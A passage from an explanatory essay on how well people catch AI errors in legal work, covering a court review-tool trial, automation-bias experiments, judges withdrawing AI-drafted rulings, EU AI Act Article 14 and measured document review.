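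The search step should prevent invented quotations like the one GPT-5 produced in Verma's casino example. The reviewer still has to decide whether a quotation proves the point and whether another page contradicts it.

### What the trial found

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 files, with up to ten minutes for each, and marked every requirement as satisfied or not. The researchers compared these answers with the majority view of three trained assistants. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

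| What the reviewer checks | Student alone | Student with tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the plaintiff sued within four years of it | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Evidence supports the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's name and last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| The papers trace every later owner of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
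| A contract or statement shows that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Someone who knows the records has sworn a declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| The request does not exceed what the complaint asked for | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points with the tool, from about 88% to 94%, cutting errors by nearly half. Students using it also spent about 37 seconds on each requirement instead of 49. The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements in the table, which require the reviewer to search many pages for a fact that is easy to confirm once found.

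Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When checking the date of the last payment, the published figures imply, students working alone wrongly rejected about 24% of the valid files, and students with the tool wrongly rejected about 13%. The share of defects caught rose less, from 91% to 97%. A false alarm delays a valid claim, whereas a missed defect can cost someone part of her wages. In reviews of files that the court should have refused outright, students alone caught eight of 11 and students with the tool caught nine.

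The catch rate rose most for requests that exceeded the complaint, from 61% to 94%, but Worledge and colleagues caution that the increase reflects only one or two cases. The trial is therefore good evidence that the tool saves time and prevents mistaken rejections, but weak evidence that it protects defendants.

The last two columns of the table also show that the students improved only slightly on the tool. Across about 1,430 decisions, the tool alone would have made roughly 100 errors, and students using it made roughly 90. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the tool's mistakes. If so, no more than about 50 of the students' errors came from the tool, and at least about 40 came from rejecting a correct recommendation. A court that wanted better results would have to reduce both kinds of error.

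The results may not carry over to court staff, who have more experience but less time. The students also worked from a checklist that the court does not normally use, and it may have improved their accuracy with or without the tool. A single session cannot show whether people who use the tool every day would come to trust it too much, and the researchers plan a year-long study at the court. The comparison uses 408 reviews, although 66 students with 12 files each would produce 792, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

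The results are an even weaker guide to legal research, where the reviewer also has to look for missing authorities.

### How automation bias arises

A reviewer with automation bias may discount evidence against the machine's answer, or may never look for it because the tool gave no warning.

This can happen even to a conscientious reviewer. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and each check takes five minutes. The reviewer finds, on average, one error for every 100 minutes of checking. If the tool improves to 99%, she finds one for every 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. She now has less reason to expect an error, so she may check less carefully and miss those that remain. Alimardani calls a similar decline in checking "verification drift."

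*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found mental workload makes automation bias worse. Recchia and colleagues also expect people to defer more when they believe the system knows more than they do. A court attorney with four minutes per file has little attention to spare, and an intern researching unfamiliar law knows little that would help them challenge a chatbot.

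A written explanation can also increase the bias. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, so their tool shows evidence from the file. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

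Researchers cannot measure automation bias by counting how often people agree with a tool, because people should usually agree with a tool that is usually right. They have to look at the items the tool got wrong:

over-reliance = share people judge correctly without the tool − share they judge correctly with it

Suppose a tool is wrong about 20 files. If reviewers without it judge 14 of them correctly and reviewers with it judge 9 correctly, over-reliance is the difference, 25 percentage points. Worledge and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that over-reliance affected a few files on most requirements, and that students gained more from correct recommendations than they lost to wrong ones.

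### The "Confirmation bias" experiments

Recchia and colleagues tested people who had reason to be suspicious because they knew the AI model was usually but not always right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's answer was right for three in four questions.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, discussed them with a chatbot, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other half on questions the model had got wrong.

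The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40, the person drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. Cross-examining a chatbot can therefore work, but only if its mistakes are inconsistent.

In the second study, people had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Each time, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

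The freelancers with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help also scored 73%. That group is too small for a firm comparison, but two of its members scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main study.

On average, research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was true even of those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A reader may confirm several true details in an answer and treat them as support for its conclusion. In the deposit example, a lawyer could confirm that the statute sets a thirty-day limit and that *Harlow* awarded double the deposit, and so become more certain of a conclusion that *Ortega* contradicts.

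Most lawyers know more about law than these participants did, and they usually know where to look. But the experiments show that telling people to research an answer can make them more confident without making them more accurate. The experiments also cast doubt on the advice to form a view before looking at the machine's answer, because the participants did this and their first view on unfamiliar questions was little better than a guess.

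### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts use risk scores, which estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the scores' effect on judges' decisions has been "at most, very modest". This suggests that judges defer to machines less readily than some critics fear.

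In a randomised field trial of 1,891 cases, some judges' decisions were made with a risk score and others without. Judges who saw the scores followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding without scores. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores on sentencing fell over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it.

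Judges who often disagree with a tool are not necessarily catching its errors. In a study of 62 judges, some improved on the algorithm's recommendations, partly by considering aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of risk.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded tools that find law or write documents, and there are good reasons to doubt that their results apply to those tools. A judge can reject a risk score because she thinks the offence deserves a harsher sentence, even if she finds nothing wrong with the score, but she usually has to find the flaw in a paragraph of legal analysis before she can reject it. Any false sentence she overlooks in a draft also becomes part of her ruling, whereas a score she ignores has no effect on it.

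The scores are also only moderately accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, studies of pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Judges may defer more to a drafting tool that is nearly always right. But judges are used to correcting their clerks' drafts, and may bring the same habits to a machine's draft. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in drafts labelled as either a clerk's or an AI tool's, and comparing how many errors judges catch in each.

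### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that they depend on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. The requirement then makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

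Green would first require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

The best reply is that refusing a flawed tool can leave an equally flawed human process in place. The Los Angeles court already grants default judgments that it should refuse, after about four minutes of review. In the trial, students with the tool missed some of its mistakes but still made fewer errors than students without it. Imperfect oversight is worthwhile if the person and the tool together do better than the person did before.

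This reply answers a blanket objection to human oversight, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence. Worledge and colleagues can defend their tool because they tested it with reviewers and published the errors. An agency that only requires an employee to sign off on each recommendation cannot defend its tool this way. The same objection applies to certificates like the one in New York's model rule if nobody measures the review behind them. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because a survey of policies cannot show how many agencies would have rejected a tool if they had been unable to promise human oversight.

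### The rulings of Judges Wingate and Neals

In 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors after their staff had used AI to help prepare them. On 30 June, the chambers of Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey released an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the opinion attributed false quotations to the defendants and to earlier decisions, and described courts as having refused to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed.

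On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. His order named the wrong parties, misquoted the law and mentioned four people who had no part in the case.

That October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether AI was involved, both judges explained what had happened. Neals (2025) wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research in the CorMedix case, although his chambers and the student's law school both prohibited it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant".

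The judges described the same failure in nearly the same words. Drafts in both chambers normally went through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool whose results law clerks verified. In each case, someone put an early draft on the public docket before any of this review took place. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft himself or who had released it.

These rulings are poor evidence that reviewers defer to machines, because the usual reviewers never checked the drafts. They show that a court also needs a way to prevent a draft from being issued as a ruling until someone has recorded that the review is complete.

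Neals replaced his spoken ban on AI research and drafting with a written one and strengthened the review process. A written ban is clearer, but the intern had already broken two bans. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors see more to gain from using the technology.

Wingate, who did not announce a ban, now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff to print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it. The printed cases would help a reviewer catch false quotations like those in the CorMedix opinion. They would not have exposed the errors about the parties, the facts and a statute that the committee listed in Wingate's own order. To find those, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the case file and the text of the statute.

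In both cases, lawyers for the losing side found the errors within about three weeks. Neals again refused to dismiss the lawsuit in his corrected opinion, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Wingate replaced his order but at first called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to restore the original to the docket, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). Errors in default judgments are more likely to go unnoticed, because a defendant who never responds to a debt claim has no lawyer to read the judgment that closely.

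### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require developers to design some court tools with human oversight in mind. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
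- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk those systems intended to help judges, or people acting on their behalf, research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The entry also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, but not purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from published decisions. A European court that adopted something like the Default Assistant would probably come under Article 14. The entry would not cover a law firm's research tool, and it is less clear how it applies to a clerk who uses a general chatbot not designed for courts.

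An amending law postponed the start of the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people knew that the model was sometimes wrong and still grew more confident in its wrong answers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to experiments that measure how well oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a court's tool has an override button and that staff have attended training. To learn whether staff catch mistakes, the inspector would need to test them on files with known errors or check a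 sample of their finished work, as some litigators do in document review.

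## Document review in litigation: human checking that is measured

In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents about the dispute. To comply, a company may have to search a million emails. Lawyers once had people read every document, but many now let software choose which ones people read, then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many relevant documents were missed. Williams considers this the one area of legal technology with robust evidence about reliability.

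### How technology-assisted review works

In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers read some of the documents and label whether each one is relevant to the request. Software learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that can start from a short description or a single relevant document. The lawyers read the top-ranked documents, the software re-ranks the rest using the new labels, and the cycle repeats until the lawyers have found nearly all the relevant documents. The documents left unread form the discard pile.

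A legal researcher also stops when her searches turn up nothing new, but she rarely tests that decision. Lawyers using TAR can test theirs by reading a random sample of the discard pile, which is called an elusion test. They use three measures:

- recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents
- precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents selected
- elusion = relevant documents in the discard pile ÷ all documents in the discard pile

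Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. Suppose the lawyers have found 18,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000 others. They read a random 2,000 of the discarded documents and find that 10 are relevant. Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is therefore about 0.5%, which means they missed about 4,500 relevant documents (900,000 × 0.005). Recall is about 80% (18,000 ÷ 22,500).

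That estimate rests on only 10 documents, and another sample might have contained six or 15. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%, which means between 2,200 and 8,300 missed documents and a recall between 68% and 89%. The lawyers would have to read four times as many documents to halve that uncertainty. If they read 8,000 and found 40 relevant ones, the recall estimate would still be 80%, but the range would narrow to between 75% and 85%.

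A low elusion rate can also hide poor recall. If the lawyers had found only 1,500 relevant documents, the same 0.5% would mean a recall of 25%.

The test also depends on how accurately the reviewer reads the sample. If she overlooks half the relevant documents in it, the true number missed is about 9,000 and recall is 67%. If she wrongly marks one in 200 irrelevant documents as relevant, she adds about 10 false positives, enough to double the elusion estimate.

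### What Blair and Maron's lawyers did not see

Before TAR, lawyers searched large collections with keywords. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested how well this worked on nearly 40,000 documents in the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals ran the searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They could ask for unlimited further searches, and each request ended only when the lawyer confirmed in writing that the results were good enough.

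For 40 of the requests, Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the collection where they expected to find missed documents. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that they came from outside the search results. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20%. True recall may be even lower, because the researchers did not count relevant documents in the parts they left unsampled.

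The searches failed because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but employees who might have been at fault called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One device had at least five names. The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing those names through the collection and stopped only because they ran out of time.

The lawyers knew the case well, and their judgments hardly changed when Blair and Maron secretly gave them some of the same documents again. But they saw only the documents the searches had found, about four in five of which were relevant, so they could judge the precision of the search but not its recall. A lawyer who reads an AI answer that omits *Ortega* also can't see what is missing.

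Salton (1986) objected that the searchers could have found more relevant documents by broadening their queries or using the system's ranking feature, though this would also have returned more irrelevant ones. This is a good objection to the claim that keyword search must perform badly in large collections, but it does not account for the lawyers' overconfidence. The study covers one lawsuit, four people and software from the 1980s, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about modern tools.

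### Grossman and Cormack's comparison with manual review

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, tested whether reading every document is safer than relying on keyword searches, which miss many relevant documents. They used data from a 2009 research exercise run by a US government institute. Its organisers wrote a mock complaint and seven requests for documents, to be answered from 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Eleven teams took part and could use any mix of software and people.

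For each request, law students or professional reviewers also read a sample of about 7,000 documents. Teams could appeal any of the reviewers' decisions to a senior lawyer, who had the final say. Grossman and Cormack used the corrected decisions to score the reviewers and two of the teams, and estimated how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

| Subject of the request | Recall, TAR | Recall, manual | Precision, TAR | Precision, manual |
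|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Football and gambling | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

The difference in average precision was statistically significant, but the difference in average recall was not. The TAR teams read only about 2% of the collection for each request.

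The 5% in the first row mostly reflects how rare the relevant documents were, rather than gross carelessness. The published figures imply that about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were relevant. Reviewers who wrongly accepted just over 4% of the irrelevant documents would have selected about 36,000 of them, along with 1,900 relevant ones.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had rejected on two of the requests. They judged that 65% of the rejections were plain mistakes. For example, under the request about destroying documents, the reviewers rejected an email from someone who would be "shredding" until 11 a.m. They attributed 31% to misunderstanding the instructions and considered only 4% open to reasonable disagreement.

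The study has a serious selection problem, which its authors acknowledge. They chose the two teams they thought most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack was on the team that handled four of the five requests. The study therefore shows that TAR can do better than manual review, as the title claims, but not that a typical firm's TAR process will. It also does not show that software can replace human reviewers, because people on Cormack's team read every document the team selected.

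The scoring could have favoured either side. The teams could consult the senior lawyer about what counted as relevant, which may have helped them, although the reviewers had more detailed written instructions. Relevant documents were also more common in the reviewers' samples than in the full collection. Grossman and Cormack think the reviewers would have missed more if they had read everything, because people get tired and inattentive when there is little to find.

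### Generative AI and the Redgrave study

With a large language model, lawyers can describe the documents they want instead of labelling examples. *Beyond the Bar* reports the first study of this approach in a live legal matter. The researchers gave GPT-4 the kind of written instructions that law firms already prepare for human reviewers.

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR, with the same company's older active-learning software. Keeling writes in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's website, that Redgrave deliberately chose a difficult set of documents. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that, among 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry, aiR found 88% of the relevant ones, while a team of 24 people working with the older software found 64%.

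An expert had judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. With so few relevant documents, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 78% to 94% for aiR and 52% to 75% for the team. Precision was 29% for aiR and 39% for the team.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and objected that the two methods had done different jobs. The team's result excluded any document that a junior reviewer had rejected, but nobody reviewed aiR's selections. They recalculated recall with the same final step for both tools:

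| Who makes the final decision | Recall, aiR | Recall, older software |
|---|---|---|
| Junior reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97% |

With either tool, human review of the software's selection lowered recall by about 30 percentage points, because the reviewers rejected many documents that the expert considered relevant. They also removed many irrelevant ones. The older software reached 97% recall only by selecting 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. By the expert's standard, fewer than one in ten of those would have been relevant, so the second row does not show that the older software was better. Cormack and Grossman accept that handing over everything it selected would be impractical. Their stronger evidence is that their own method, trained on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' decisions, roughly matched aiR.

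Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and the study covers only one matter and one set of confidential prompts. But Redgrave gave Cormack and Grossman its data, so they could test the main claim.

The reanalysis also raises doubts about who is right when reviewers disagree. The junior reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers accepted. They agreed on 32% of all the documents that either considered relevant. Earlier studies of professional reviewers found agreement between 16% and 35% on this measure. Even one expert judging the same documents twice agreed with himself on only 60% to 81%. A recall of 64% therefore partly reflects differences of opinion about relevance.

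Comparisons between tools may be more reliable than the recall figures. *Variations in Relevance Judgments (2025)* reports that when new assessors judged a standard search collection, they often disagreed, but the ranking of the search systems remained stable.

An elusion test samples documents, so it works the same way whichever software made the selection. American courts approved older forms of technology-assisted review in 2012 and 2015. But the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) noted that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant.

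### Whether the method carries over to legal research

Williams argues that it does not, for three reasons. First, document review sorts a fixed set of documents, while an AI-generated memo is a single piece of writing, not a sample. Second, reviewers can establish the right answer for a sample of documents at reasonable cost, but checking a memo may mean redoing the research. Third, courts accept some rate of error in document review. The rules require a reasonable search proportionate to the case, so missing 5% of the relevant emails may be acceptable, whereas citing one fake case in a brief can lead to a sanction.

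His argument is strongest for missing authorities. The main obstacle there is that a single decision can determine the outcome of a case, not the lack of a fixed set, since a state's published decisions are one. Suppose there are 100,000 decisions and the tool has missed only *Ortega*. A random sample of 2,000 has a 2% chance of including it. Nor would it help a lawyer to know that a tool had found 80% of the relevant cases if *Ortega* was among the other 20%.

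It is weaker for human review itself. A firm reviews hundreds of memos and briefs a year, often with the same people and procedures. Although one memo is not a sample, the firm can treat a year's reviews as a population and estimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Williams himself says that a reviewer's catch rate can be measured for a given tool and task.

### Planting known errors

One way to measure the catch rate is to insert known errors into drafts before review. Verma and Liu and colleagues tested AI models this way, and a firm could do the same with its lawyers. A librarian could replace a real citation with a fake one, change what a brief says a case decided, or delete the controlling case and every mention of it. She would keep a list of the changes and count how many the reviewers found. Suppose that after a year the results are:

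| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 40 | 36 | 90% | 76% to 97% |
| Misrepresentation | 40 | 22 | 55% | 38% to 71% |
| Missing authority | 20 | 5 | 25% | 9% to 49% |

The combined catch rate is 63%, but it depends on the mix of errors the librarian chose, so the separate rates are more useful. In this example, the firm should spend its next hour of training on reading cases and researching independently, because its reviewers already look up citations fairly well.

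The results can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If the reviewers found 11 real misrepresentations in the same drafts and caught 55% of the planted ones, there were probably about 20 real ones (11 ÷ 0.55), which leaves about nine undetected. This assumes that the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones. A librarian who invents obviously wrong holdings will overestimate the share of real errors her reviewers catch. She could reduce this risk by reusing mistakes that AI tools have made, such as the *Second Life* error in the Stanford study.

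Planting errors frequently would also distort the results, because reviewers who expect one in every draft will search harder than usual. The firm would have to plant them sparingly and without warning. At one error in every ten drafts, it would need 1,000 drafts to plant the 100 errors in the table. A small firm could not do this alone, but several firms could pool their results if they used the same kinds of error.

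The firm must also remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed before it sends a draft out. Drafts from the chambers of Judges Neals and Wingate became public before the usual review. A firm that made the same mistake during a test would file a brief citing a fake case that it had written itself. It could avoid this risk by testing reviewers on copies of old briefs, although they might then guess that it was a test.

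### Sampling finished work

A firm can also run something close to an elusion test on citations its reviewers have passed. Suppose its briefs contain 10,000 citations in a year and reviewers correct 300. A senior lawyer who did not work on the briefs reads a random 500 of the remaining 9,700 and finds five that are wrong. That is 1%, so about 97 errors remain, and the reviewers' catch rate is 300 ÷ 397, or about 76%. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 57% to 90%.

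This test uses real errors, and reviewers cannot prepare for it. But the firm has to record every correction, and at 15 minutes per citation the senior lawyer needs 125 hours to read the sample. If she finds a serious error in a brief already before a court, the firm may have to correct it publicly. That gives some firms a reason not to look, although an opponent could find the error later.

To find missing authorities, someone would have to research the questions again without seeing the original answers. Even if an expert redid 20 memos this way and found nothing missing, the true share of memos with missing authorities could still be as high as one in seven.

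In document review, the elusion test estimates what the lawyers missed in the collection they are about to hand over. A firm's catch rate describes its past reviews and may change when the firm adopts a new tool or hires new lawyers.
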